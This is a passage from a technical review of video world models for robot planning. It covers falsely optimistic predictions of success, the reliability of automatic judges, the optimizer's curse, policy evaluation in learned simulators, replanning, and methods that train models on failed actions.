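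Before generating any video, Li and colleagues had a vision-language model check each image and instruction. It rejected 198 of the 228 impossible requests (86.8%). They don't report how many ordinary instructions it would reject, so the check's practical value is unclear.

RoboTrustBench also includes 101 instructions to cause harm, such as by breaking an object or attacking a person. Raters gave Kling one of the two lowest safety scores on nine of ten videos about damaging the surroundings. In a follow-up test, the researchers added a request to refuse and take no action. The share of unsafe videos fell from 90% to 50%, so Kling still often produced the harmful action.

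### How reliable the judges are

Most of these results depend on an automatic judge at some point, and the evidence that such judges are reliable is mixed. Yang and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human labels on 87.8% of 294 optimism-bias comparisons. Their public dataset card, *Optimism Bias World Model Benchmark* (2026), lists a best AUC of only 0.598 for the same task. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen biased video as more biased than a randomly chosen unbiased one, so guessing would give 0.5.

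The two figures cannot both describe the same judge on the same labels. The paper's judge caught 87.1% of the biased videos and correctly cleared 89.6% of the others, which implies an AUC of at least 0.871 × 0.896, or 0.78. The card describes a different setup, with more frames and with hints about the alteration. Changing the frames and the question may have produced a much better judge.

However, the paper's figure may overstate how well the final version performs. The paper describes its test samples as held out, but the card lists only 286 usable labels in total, so the researchers probably had few other labels for choosing the frames and the wording. The reported rates also imply that about 70% of the test videos were biased, so a judge that always answered "biased" would have been right that often.

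The judge's reliability also varied between models. For Happy Horse, the judge used a more lenient question because changes in wording alter the look of text-driven videos. It caught only a third of the videos that humans had marked as clearly biased, so Happy Horse's failure preservation of 56.4% is probably too high. For Wan2.1, the test set had no clearly biased videos, so the judge's perfect score there doesn't show whether it can detect bias in that model.

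Judges tend to be better at telling whether a task was finished than whether what happened was possible. Li and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with human raters using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On task completion, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human raters was 0.509, not far below the 0.581 between human raters. On whether the arm and object interacted plausibly, its agreement was only 0.231, compared with 0.412 between humans.

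The gap is especially clear for Kling. Human ratings of its realism fell from 0.608 on ordinary instructions to 0.374 on impossible ones, while GPT-5.4's ratings barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.782. A developer who relied on GPT-5.4 alone would see high task completion scores and steady realism scores, and have little reason to suspect that the white cup was invented.

Some judges also overestimate success. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's scores for task progress averaged about one point higher than human scores across roughly 100 generated videos. GPT-4o sometimes gave a success or near-success score to a video in which the scene had hardly changed. Measures that don't use a language model can also overestimate success. Xu and colleagues' measure compares predictions by their distance in a latent space. For 15 failing actions, it labelled 13 of one model's predictions as successes,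 while a majority of judgments made by viewing the videos labelled only eight that way.

Combining several judges may not solve this. Khose and colleagues tested five vision-language models as judges of task completion on six datasets. The best reached an F1 score of 69.5%, where F1 combines the share of its "success" verdicts that were right with the share of real successes that it found. Some judges reported success too often and others too rarely, but on different datasets, so combining their verdicts did not cancel out the errors.

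## What planners do with false successes

False successes can harm a planner in two ways. If the prediction depends only on the goal, every candidate action looks equally good, as on Wang and colleagues' tabletop. If only some actions produce false successes, the planner can still choose between actions, but its search will find and favour the falsely successful ones.

### Searching among candidates

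Suppose 5% of the candidate ways to lift a milk carton would work, and the model predicts success for all of those and for 30% of the ones that would fail. Of 1,000 candidates, 50 would work, and the model wrongly predicts success for 285 of the other 950. The planner can't distinguish between the two groups, so the candidate it picks works 50/335, or about 15%, of the time.

Trying more candidates only raises the chance that at least one looks successful. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot lifts the carton.

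| Candidates tried | No false successes | 3% false successes | 30% false successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 36% | 15% |
| 100 | 99% | 64% | 15% |

At a false-success rate of 3%, a choice that looks successful works 64% of the time. At 8.7%, about the rate for the baseline in *DreamTrue*, the planner's choice would work 38% of the time. One model that Yang and colleagues tested had a false-success rate of 60%.

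The damage also depends on how many of the candidate actions would work. If half would, a planner using even the model with 30% false successes chooses one that works 77% of the time. False successes therefore matter most on hard tasks, where good actions are rare.

Generating several videos per action may help. If false successes occur at random, 2.7% of failing actions will look successful in all three of three videos, and an action chosen this way works about 66% of the time. But if the same failing actions look successful every time, the extra videos don't help. Many planners also resample around their best-scoring candidates, which can concentrate the search on failing actions that look successful.

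### The optimizer's curse

Most planners use a graded score, such as the predicted distance to the goal, instead of a yes or no. The same problem then appears as the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The highest estimate averages 1.5 with 10 such options and 2.5 with 100, though every option is still worth zero.

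The estimates in this example are unbiased. The overstatement comes entirely from picking the highest one, so a planner can be overoptimistic even with an unbiased model. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirmed after replacing some faulty simulation results.

Overstating the value of the chosen option does no harm if it is still the best one, but the choice goes wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a firm grip is worth 1 and the model estimates it exactly, while 100 unfamiliar grips are each worth 0 and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate among the unfamiliar grips will be about 2.5, so the planner will almost always choose a worthless one. Discounting each estimate according to its reliability would fix this,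 but only if the planner knows which estimates are unreliable.

### How well scores select actions

*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) measured how much a world-action model could gain from better selection. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues used Cosmos Policy, the model whose value estimates hardly changed when Xu and colleagues reversed its actions. At each of 48 decisions in simulated household tasks, they drew 16 candidates and ran each one from the same restored state, with the same policy completing the task. A random choice succeeded 68.9% of the time. Choosing a successful candidate whenever there was one would have raised this to 79.2%.

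The three scores tested recovered none of that gain. The model's own value estimate and a vision-language model's judgment of progress each reached 66.7%, and a measure of similarity to the current image reached 68.8%. The small shortfalls below random selection are not meaningful, because the choice of candidate could change the outcome at only six of the 48 decisions. At the other 42, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed. At those six, about 18% of candidates succeeded. Two of the scores picked no successful candidate and the third picked one. Random selection would be expected to pick about one.

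A second experiment with 64 decisions gave a similar result. Ideal selection would have raised success from 50.2% to 59.4%, but the best score reached only 51.6%. Breaking ties at random nearly eliminated that gain.

Wishful bias could have contributed, because Cosmos Policy receives the instruction and its predicted images for different candidates were nearly identical, differing by 0.6% on average. But the candidate actions also differed little, and the researchers did not vary the instruction. Nor could they tell whether the predictions failed to show the successful outcomes or the scores failed to reflect them. The study is therefore evidence of poor selection, but how much the goal text contributed is unknown.

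Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested two released models that predict compressed states. The goal could not have influenced these predictions, because an image of it was used only to score how far each predicted state was from the goal. On PointMaze, a task that involves steering a ball through a maze, the planner used one of the models with a small search. Its final candidates included a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes, but the top-scored plan succeeded in only 56.2%. A random final candidate succeeded 34.0% of the time, so choosing by score helped but still missed more than a third of the available successes.

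To find where the error came from, Zhang and Li applied the same score to the image each plan actually led to. They measured regret, where 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 is the average for a random pick. On PointMaze, regret fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error came from the predictions. On Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. That planner would have chosen badly even with perfect predictions, because the distance was a poor guide to success.

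Scoring 9,000 plans instead of 320 raised the success rate of a single PointMaze plan from 61.8% to 77.1%, so a larger search can help even when the score is unreliable. But after the larger search, the top-scored candidate did no better than a random final candidate (75.7% versus 76.9%), because thirty rounds of selection had already removed most of the plans that the score could distinguish.

Selection can also work well. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) had a robot policy propose eight action sequences at each step and used a goal-free world model to choose among them. Success across 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On the seven tasks with room to improve, choosing with the model gave 82% of the gain that choosing with the true simulator would have given. The planner had an advantage because its targets were images from an expert's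 run, only a few steps ahead. Success stayed near zero on tasks with new objects or motions, where the policy rarely proposed anything useful.

These last two studies concern prediction errors and scoring, not wishful bias. The clearest evidence that goal text can make a planner choose badly is still Wang and colleagues' small tabletop experiment.

### Policies trained on imagined attempts

Reinforcement learning inside a world model also searches over actions, but it stores the results in the policy. The policy tries actions in generated videos and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. *WoVR* (2026) warns that this can reward the policy for exploiting the model's systematic errors instead of getting better at the task.

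Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, trained a policy this way. From each real starting image, the policy makes eight attempts inside a video model driven by its commands. A separate network labels each finished video as a success or a failure. Training then makes the actions from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely, using

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

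If two of the eight attempts look successful, each of those two gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the other six gets about −0.6. A false success gets the same advantage as a real one. If all eight look successful, the system discards the group, so the policy would learn nothing from a model that always predicted success.

Because a model trained mainly on successes would be a poor training environment, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the policy's own real attempts, including failures. In simulation, the average success rate over four tasks rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 such attempts and to 57.6% with 1,280. The best alternative given the same attempts reached 37.3% and 42.4%. On a real robot that had to fit a square piece over a stick with 5 mm of clearance, success rose from 53% to 70%. With 30 trials per policy, that is five more successes, which could be chance.

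The paper shows both a correct and a missed prediction of failure on the real task. In the correct one, the square is misaligned with the stick and does not go on. In the missed one, the video matches the real attempt until the final frame, but does not show the square getting stuck. Small errors like this matter because the reward depends on the outcome. The labelling network had an F1 score above 0.95, but it can't detect that a convincing video is false. Zhu and colleagues describe such misses as relatively rare. Their video model receives only earlier frames and commands, so goal text can't be the cause.

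*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also identifies near-successes as a weakness of video world models. It alternates between training the world model and training the policy, adding each updated policy's attempts to the world model's data. The new data matters because an updated policy may reach situations where the old model was never accurate. *HaWMPO* (2026) keeps the world model fixed and penalizes imagined attempts that seem unreliable. It averaged 63.7% success on three parts of LIBERO, 6.9 points above WMPO under the same conditions, so false predictions were probably holding the policy back.

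Developers can also select successful videos and train a policy to imitate them. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) generated 400 videos per task, and people selected 25 to 50 that showed success. Training on these raised the policy's real success rate on unfamiliar objects and instructions from 38.7% to 83.4%. This selection could easily have favoured false successes, but the policy mainly needed to learn which object to go for, and it can learn that from a video even if the grasp shown is slightly wrong. Guo and colleagues did not expect their model to be accurate enough to improve how the policy carries out familiar instructions.

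*WoVR+* (2026) gives a hint that this kind of data overstates success. Filtering for success left 401 trajectories from 500 real rollouts (about 80%) and 480 from 512 imagined ones (about 94%). If the same policy produced both sets, the model made the policy look more successful than it was. Training on the imagined trajectories still raised success from 71% to 91% when the objects started in fixed positions, but only from 72.7% to 76.6% when the positions varied.

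### Predicted and real success rates

A world model used to test policies can predict success rates that are too high or too low. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested the system now called WorldGym against the LIBERO simulator. They used the robot policy OpenVLA, which had produced some of the world model's training data, and versions of OpenVLA with random noise added to the actions.

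| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success predicted by the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four task groups | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| OpenVLA with noise level 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| OpenVLA with noise level 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA with noise level 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The model underrated the familiar policy and greatly overrated the unfamiliar actions. Quevedo and colleagues point out that it ranked the three noisy policies correctly. It also ranked the four task groups correctly for the original policy. But it reversed the true order of the first two rows, so a developer relying on it would choose a policy that fails 91% of the time. The estimates are uncertain enough that this reversal might not recur, though the overrating of the noisy policy is much too large to dismiss.

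Google DeepMind's results were more encouraging. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted the video generator Veo to predict from robot poses and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately on familiar tasks but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The same was true when the researchers changed the background or added unfamiliar objects. People scored the videos, so an overgenerous automatic judge could not have affected the result. The tests lasted only eight seconds, and the model still simulated contact with small objects poorly. In one video, a new object appeared as the gripper handled another.

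Guo and colleagues also found that Ctrl-World tended to underestimate success. It predicted whether policies went for the right object more accurately than whether they completed the movement. Its training data included about 19,000 failed attempts, which may have made it less likely to predict false successes. But *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that Ctrl-World systematically overestimated success on a different set of tasks, especially for weak policies. The direction of a model's error therefore also depends on the tasks and policies.

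Several studies find that predicted success rates are squeezed together. In *ProWorld* (2026), a model trained without failure data gave this relation to real success, in percentages:

predicted = 0.76 × real + 18.41

The model would predict an 18% success rate for a policy that never succeeds and 94% for one that always succeeds. It overrates policies with real success rates below about 77% and underrates those above it. If the predictions followed a straight line exactly, they would still rank policies correctly, but a 10-point difference between policies would shrink to 7.6 points, and a developer would need about 1.7 times as many trials to detect it. Adding failure data lowered the prediction for a policy that never succeeds to 10.5% but raised the correlation with real results only from 0.93 to 0.95, so a high correlation can occur alongside a large inflation of low success rates.

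A high rank correlation can also hide errors in ranking the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies in a version of Wan2.2 trained on LIBERO. The predicted success rates had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator's, but they were too low for the three strongest policies, whose true rates were 79%, 82% and 85%. Subtracting the reported errors gives predictions of 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which puts the best policy last of the three. The PrimeSim model ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 points on average, so a learned simulator can avoid this problem.

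Other recent systems also report close agreement with real robots. *WoVR+* reports a correlation of 0.97, though over only six combinations of task and policy. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose training data came from a robot's own undirected play, reports 0.88. But good results on one set of policies may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues found that the most accurate simulator for a real humanoid depended on the task and on what they measured. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. Reinforcement learning inside a simulator can produce that kind of policy, so a developer should not rely on the same simulator to test it.

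Some of the inflation may come from the automatic judge. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) checked its judge on 24 real successes and 24 real failures. The judge labelled six of the failures as successes and made no other errors. At that rate, a policy that never succeeds would score 25% even in a perfect world model.

These comparisons show that absolute success rates are unreliable and most likely to be inflated for weak or unfamiliar policies. Rankings are more reliable, but they can be wrong when policies perform similarly or behave very differently. The comparisons don't isolate wishful bias, because none varies the goal text while holding the actions fixed.

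### What replanning corrects

Replanning means executing the first part of a plan, taking a new camera image and planning again. If the model predicted that the carton would rise but the carton slipped, the next image shows it on the table, and the planner can try again from the true state. This keeps errors in the predicted state from building up over the whole task. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze test with the larger search, replanning raised success from 77.1% to 91.0%.

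Replanning also hid how poorly the score selected plans. With replanning, PointMaze success was about 90% after both the small and the large search. Yet after the small search, the score often failed to select a successful plan when one was available, and after the large search, it did no better than chance among the final candidates. Zhang and Li therefore recommend also reporting success without replanning, along with a direct measure of how well the score selects plans.

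A new image does not correct the model's predictions of what an action will do. If the model wrongly predicts that pinching the cap will lift the carton, it may make the same prediction after every drop. If a pinch works 15% of the time and a drop does no damage, five independent attempts give a 56% chance of at least one success. But the robot may also repeat a pinch that can never work until time runs out, and if a drop bursts the carton, no later plan can undo it. Wang and colleagues' planner replanned after every push, but this did not prevent failure when its predictor received the instruction.

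Replanning does not fix a poor score either. Alrasheed and colleagues found that it raised success only from 23% to 30% when the model looked five steps ahead, because the goal was usually much further away. When the model looked 30 steps ahead, replanning raised success from 36% to 52%. Even when the true simulator made the predictions, a planner looking five steps ahead succeeded 92% of the time with the target five steps away, but only 41% of the time with the target twenty steps away. A score based on distance penalizes good actions that can move the robot away from the goal at first, such as getting into position for a grasp.

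The correction also depends on the new image being real. When a developer tests or trains a policy inside a world model, each new image comes from the same model that made the error. If the robot misses a cup but the video shows the cup in its hand, the policy will carry on as if the robot were holding it. The error can also make a policy look worse than it is. Guo and colleagues saw real robots keep retrying after a failed attempt, but their world model did not always reproduce this behavior.

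## Treating the requested future as a proposal

A video of success can be a useful target even though it is a poor forecast. In the last section's example, a planner whose model passed 30% of the bad grips chose a working one only 15% of the time, because just 5% of the candidates worked. Suppose a text-conditioned model proposes the grips instead, and 60% of its proposals work. Of 1,000 proposals, the same check passes all 600 good ones and 120 of the 400 bad ones, so the planner chooses a working grip 83% of the time.

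This works only if the check doesn't make the same errors as the proposer. If both models learned from the same successful recordings and the check passes 80% of the bad proposals, the figure falls to 65%, which is little better than choosing a proposal at random.

### UniPi

Early versions of this idea had no check. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi, which plans by generating a video. A diffusion model receives the current image and an instruction, generates a few widely spaced frames of the task, and then fills in the frames between them. A small inverse dynamics model, trained separately, infers the robot's commands from the frames. For speed, the robot in the experiments executed the whole sequence without taking a new image.

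The design needs no reward function, because the text specifies the goal. One video model can be used with robots that have different motors, since only the small inverse dynamics model depends on the robot. In one simulated task, a robot had to paint a block by placing it in a bowl and then put it in a specified position, for example to the right of a cyan block. UniPi succeeded 53% of the time on instructions it had seen in training and 46% on new combinations. The best of four alternatives succeeded 13% and 10% of the time.

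Du and colleagues report a success rate of 77.1% for real robot images, but they measured it without running a robot. A classifier judged from the last frame of each generated video whether the task was finished, so the figure is the share of videos that appeared to end in success. The researchers acknowledge that the model may invent objects or movements when the camera doesn't show the whole scene.

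### Videos that no action could produce

An inverse dynamics model returns commands even for impossible frames. If the frames show an apple jumping from the table into the hand, no correct command exists, and the network extrapolates.

*Dream.exe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot could complete tasks by copying the motion in generated videos. Video models received a starting image and a task, and a simulated robot then followed the path of the robot's hand in each video. With videos from SeedDance 2.0, the best general-purpose model, the robot completed 16.5% of the tasks. Part of this loss comes from converting video to motion. Recordings of actual robot attempts, converted in the same way, succeeded only 60.4% of the time, or 98.1% when the simulator supplied the true depth of each point. Most failures involved phantom grasps or breakdowns in the arm's motion.

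Automatic judges did not help identify the executable videos. Across 11 model configurations, their ratings of physical plausibility had a correlation of −0.03 with success. Zhao and colleagues write that human ratings show the same pattern, but in their published averages, human plausibility ratings have a correlation of about 0.64 with success. Automatic judges ranked the model LTX 2.3 first on plausibility, while people ranked it last, and it also came last in execution. Eleven averages are a small sample, but people may be able to spot many bad plans that current automatic judges miss.

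Training the generator to produce executable motion helps only partly. *EVA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) decodes each generated video into commands and rewards the generator when the commands are smooth and stay within the robot's speed and acceleration limits. On 21 simulated two-armed tasks, the share of videos that human raters judged perfect, including a finished task, rose from 68.1% to 83.8%. Execution success rose only from 45.8% to 52.3%, so the gap grew from about 22 to 32 points. The reward doesn't cover what happens to objects, and a video of an apple rising in a loose hand can decode into smooth commands.

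### Training actions to match the imagined video

Qiao and colleagues use a second model to predict whether the actions a model generates would produce the result shown in its video. They fine-tuned Cosmos 3, which generates a video and actions together, on 40 to 200 real robot-arm demonstrations per task. The tasks were closing a laptop, putting a duck of the requested colour in a basket, pushing a T-shaped block into position and stacking four cups.

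At four points during fine-tuning, they generated 100 attempts from 20 starting states. In each attempt, Cosmos 3 continued its imagined video from its own frames, while Ctrl-World, the command-driven model described earlier, predicted what the accompanying actions would do. A classifier judged the last frame of each. Success in Cosmos 3's imagined videos rose from 18% to 50% during fine-tuning, while success in Ctrl-World's predictions stayed between 6% and 13%, leaving a gap of 41 points at the end. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) suggests that such gaps may arise because a network's internal features can be good enough to predict a plausible video without being in a form that the action part can use.

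The true gap was probably smaller. On the real robot, the fine-tuned model succeeded 43.4% of the time, much closer to the imagined 50% than to the 6–13% that Ctrl-World predicted. The comparison is loose, because the model version and the mix of tasks may have differed, and the real robot received fresh camera images while Ctrl-World worked from its own predictions. But Ctrl-World seems to have underestimated success on average, as Guo and colleagues also found in their own tests.

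#### The training loop

Qiao and colleagues then use the disagreement as a training signal:

1. Cosmos 3 receives an image and the instruction, and generates a video and a short sequence of actions.
2. Ctrl-World receives the same image and the actions, but not the instruction, and generates a second video.
3. The end of the second video supplies the next image for Cosmos 3, and the loop runs five times. The imagined video never supplies this image.
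4. The software scores the attempt and updates only the part of Cosmos 3 that generates actions.

The score for each step is

r = −λ₁ · D(imagined video, predicted video) − λ₂ · D(last predicted frame, goal image)

where D is the mean squared difference between pixels, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. The goal image comes from a demonstration, and the second term counts only at the end of the attempt. The software compares 16 attempts from the same start and makes the actions from the better-scoring ones more likely. Both video generators stay frozen, so the training can't raise the score by making the imagined video less ambitious. It has to change the actions.

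Suppose Cosmos 3 generates a video of a milk carton rising but proposes pinching the cap. If Ctrl-World predicts that the carton will drop, the two videos don't match and the pinch gets a low score. A firm grip that lifts the carton in both videos gets a high score.

The results on the real robot were good. The table also includes π₀.₅, an established robot policy that the researchers adapted to the same demonstrations.

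| Task | Trials | Before | After | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 50 | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Duck | 60 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| T-shaped block | 90 | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
| Cups | 30 | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | | 43.4% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

The trial counts are for Qiao and colleagues' model and are calculated from its reported successes and success rates. Its gains on the laptop, block and cup tasks are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. There was little room for improvement on the duck task.

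#### What caused the improvement

It is less clear that the imagined video caused these gains. On the laptop task, Qiao and colleagues compared scores that used the video term alone, the goal-image term alone, and both. Each score improved steadily in training, but the researchers don't report how well the three resulting policies closed a real laptop. The goal image alone might have produced much of the improvement. If so, the method would be closer to ordinary planning towards a goal image than to learning from an imagined video.

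The comparison also shows that a higher score doesn't always mean more success. In all three versions, the scores kept rising, but the classifier's estimate of success in Ctrl-World's videos peaked after 9 to 11 updates and then fell. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved away from the kind of actions Ctrl-World predicts well. They use this estimate only to compare training signals, and its fall doesn't necessarily mean that the policy got worse in the real world.

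Scores for successful and failed attempts differed clearly on the laptop and cup tasks but overlapped substantially on the duck and block tasks. Comparing pixels may contribute to the overlap, because a small object in the wrong place changes few of them.

Ctrl-World can also be too optimistic, like the command-driven models in MiraBench. If it wrongly shows the cap pinch lifting the carton, its video matches the imagined one and the training rewards the pinch. A model that is pessimistic on average can still make this error for particular actions, and training searches for actions that score well. In the real trials, such errors didn't cancel the benefit on these four tasks.

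### Moving the plan to a feasible path

*Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, by Ziakas, Bar and Russo, describes a method that corrects each video plan before the robot acts on it. In this method, GVP-WM, the video model Wan2.1 receives an image of the start and an image of the goal and fills in the frames between them. The last frame therefore shows success by construction. An encoder turns the frames into latent states, z₁ᵛⁱᵈ, z₂ᵛⁱᵈ and so on. GVP-WM then looks for states z and actions a that minimize

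λᵥ Σ ‖φ(z_t) − φ(z_tᵛⁱᵈ)‖² + λ_g ‖z_T − z_goal‖² + λᵣ Σ ‖a_t‖²

subject to z_{t+1} = f(recent states, recent actions)

The first term keeps the path close to the video. The function φ scales each state to length 1, so only its direction matters. The second term pulls the final state towards the goal, and the third discourages large actions. The condition on the second line requires each state to match what the dynamics model f predicts from the earlier states and actions. The goal is used only in the cost and the video, not in f, as in Wang and colleagues' remedy for copying.

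The search starts from the video's own states, with every action set to zero. This path usually breaks the condition, because objects move while the robot does nothing. GVP-WM starts with a low penalty for such violations and raises it each round, which pushes the path towards frames that are possible under f. The robot executes the first action, and the method solves the problem again from the new image. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, the goal term had ten times the weight of the video term, so the result is a compromise between the two and not strictly the feasible path nearest to the video.

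Ziakas and colleagues tested GVP-WM on Push-T and on Wall, where an agent has to get around a barrier. The table shows success rates over 50 simulated trials per setting, for goals 25 or 50 steps away.

| Method | Push-T, 25 | Push-T, 50 | Wall, 25 | Wall, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics, original Wan2.1 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| Inverse dynamics, fine-tuned Wan2.1 | 10% | 0% | 40% | 18% |
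| GVP-WM, original Wan2.1 | 56% | 12% | 86% | 76% |
| GVP-WM, fine-tuned Wan2.1 | 80% | 30% | 94% | 90% |
| Search with the same dynamics model, no video | 74% | 28% | 92% | 74% |
| GVP-WM, expert's video | 98% | 72% | 100% | 100% |

GVP-WM did far better than using inverse dynamics to convert the same videos directly into actions. Impossible frames explain only part of the difference, because inverse dynamics reached 52% on the shorter Push-T task even with an expert's video, which is feasible by definition.

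The comparison with the video-free search is less favourable. With fine-tuned videos, GVP-WM led by 2 to 6 points in three of the four settings, or one to three trials out of 50. Only its lead on the longer Wall task is hard to explain by chance. The clearer benefit was speed. GVP-WM took 86 seconds per attempt to plan the shorter Push-T task, while the search took 277. For Push-T goals 80 steps away, no method succeeded in more than 6% of trials without an expert's video.

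#### When the video hurts

GVP-WM did worse on the shorter Push-T task with videos from the original Wan2.1 than with no video (56% against 68%). The difference is six trials, so it could be due to chance, but there is good reason to expect these videos to hurt performance. In some, the agent passed through the T-shaped block or jumped to the goal, and in others the block changed shape.

The starting point of the search may matter more than the term that pulls the search towards the video. When Ziakas and colleagues kept that term but started from random states, success with the same poor videos was 66%. With good videos, the same change lowered success from 82% to 60% for fine-tuned Wan2.1.

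Forcing the path to match the video exactly and optimizing only the actions cut success to 12%, even with the fine-tuned videos. The freedom to depart from the proposal is therefore essential to the method. It also lets GVP-WM work from blurred videos. Success on the shorter Push-T task was still 82% after every ten frames of an expert's video were averaged, because the blurred frames follow a route that works.

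"Feasible" here means only that the path is consistent with the dynamics model. For Push-T, that model learned from expert demonstrations, so it may have the success prior described earlier. For Wall, it learned from random movements. If the model wrongly predicts that an impossible push would work, GVP-WM will accept a plan that relies on it. Ziakas and colleagues list such errors as a limitation, and they have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

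### When the model imagines failure

Both methods start from a video that shows success. But in the *GreenWAM* review described at the start, the video correctly showed the robot failing in 19 of 20 failures in uncluttered scenes, even though the policy had learned each task from 50 successful demonstrations.

This seems to contradict Qiao and colleagues' 41-point gap, but the two studies tested different kinds of prediction. GreenWAM predicts about one second at a time and then receives a new image of the scene. If a hand is holding a block and the proposed actions don't open the hand, it's fairly easy to predict that the hand will still hold the block a second later. In Qiao and colleagues' test, Cosmos 3 had to predict the rest of the task from its own frames, with no new image to show that something had gone wrong. The models' training also differed. GreenWAM's world-action training used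 only successes, but its earlier training in other modes, such as predicting video from commands, could include failed attempts.

A model that makes short predictions can even wrongly predict failure. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) describes models that reach the target but keep predicting, and performing, another moment of holding the object instead of releasing it. The same video network showed the release when it generated a clip of its normal length, so the paper attributes the error to adapting the network to short predictions.

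The review's 13 failures of perception occurred in scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. In some, the video did not match what then happened, while in others it correctly showed the robot grasping the wrong object. An earlier paper, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), attributes failures more generally to the visual plan. In one of its examples, the video shows a robot picking up bread before opening the oven, and the real robot does the same and gets stuck. *GreenWAM* argues that this explanation fits unfamiliar scenes, but that in familiar ones the model predicts the result and still produces the wrong action.

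Its larger measurements support this. In changed scenes, success fell from 85% in episodes with the most accurate predictions to 27% in those with the least accurate. In familiar scenes, success stayed between 86% and 96% for all but the 6% of episodes with the largest prediction errors. A strange scene could worsen both the prediction and the action, so this correlation alone doesn't show that bad predictions cause failures. But a training experiment also suggests that they do. Devoting a tenth of the policy's training examples to pure video prediction raised success in changed scenes by 8.0 points, with no significant change in familiar ones.

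A training signal based only on mismatch would miss the 19 familiar-scene failures. If the imagined video shows the block still in the hand and the actions keep it there, the two futures match, and the first term of Qiao and colleagues' score is high. The failure is apparent only by comparison with the goal image. A planner could therefore compare the imagined video with the request and generate another proposal when the video falls short. This check wouldn't help when the video wrongly shows success, so those cases need a separate prediction from the actions.

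## Training models to predict failure

Predicting the outcome separately, from the actions, can catch a bad plan only if the model has learned what bad actions do. Models can't learn this from most recordings. Between August and October 2026, several groups published ways to train models on the outcomes of bad actions. The results were often good, but a model can also predict fewer false successes without getting better at telling good actions from bad ones.

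### Replaying altered demonstrations

CureWM, the repair method that Xu and colleagues propose, starts from a recorded success. It divides the recording into phases such as approach, grasp and carry, selects a point to intervene, and alters only the commands from that point on. It uses the six alterations from MiraBench, including the weak grip and the early release, each at several strengths.

The researchers then run each altered sequence in a simulator or on the robot to learn its true outcome. For LIBERO-Goal, this produced 822 training records, with 580 successes and 242 failures. They fine-tune a released model on both kinds together with its original data. They don't change the network or its loss, and they don't give the network any information about which successes and failures share a beginning.

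For the milk carton, this would give recordings of a firm grip that lifts it, a slightly weaker grip that also lifts it, and a much weaker one that drops it. Because all three share the same image and instruction, training should penalize a model that ignores the commands or copies the outcome from the instruction. However, Xu and colleagues did not test for copying by changing the text.

#### Results in simulation

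The main test used Cosmos Policy. The researchers counted a prediction as optimistic if the model gave a failing sequence a value above 0.5. They compared CureWM with a baseline that received the same amount of extra training on only the original data.

On 484 new failing sequences from LIBERO-Goal, optimism was 79.5% for the baseline and 30.2% for the main CureWM model. The main model was the best of four training runs. The other three gave 37.6% to 43.0%, and the average of all four was 37.9%. The test also included 1,196 altered sequences that succeeded, and the AUC for telling these from the failures rose from 0.495, about chance, to 0.743.

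This improvement helps a planner, but only to a limited extent. With a cut-off of 0.5, the baseline accepts 69% of the successful sequences and 80% of the failing ones, so a sequence it accepts is less likely to work than one chosen at random. CureWM accepts 62% of the successful sequences and 30% of the failing ones. If only 5% of a planner's candidates would work, an accepted candidate works about 4% of the time with the baseline and 10% with CureWM. If half would work, the figures are 46% and 67%.

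The gains came from three of the six alterations. The AUC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips, from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases and from 0.41 to 0.72 for wrist tilts, but hardly changed for the other three. The training set had 56 to 67 failures for each of the first three and only 7 to 32 for each of the others. More examples might therefore help, although the baseline was already good at recognizing overshoots.

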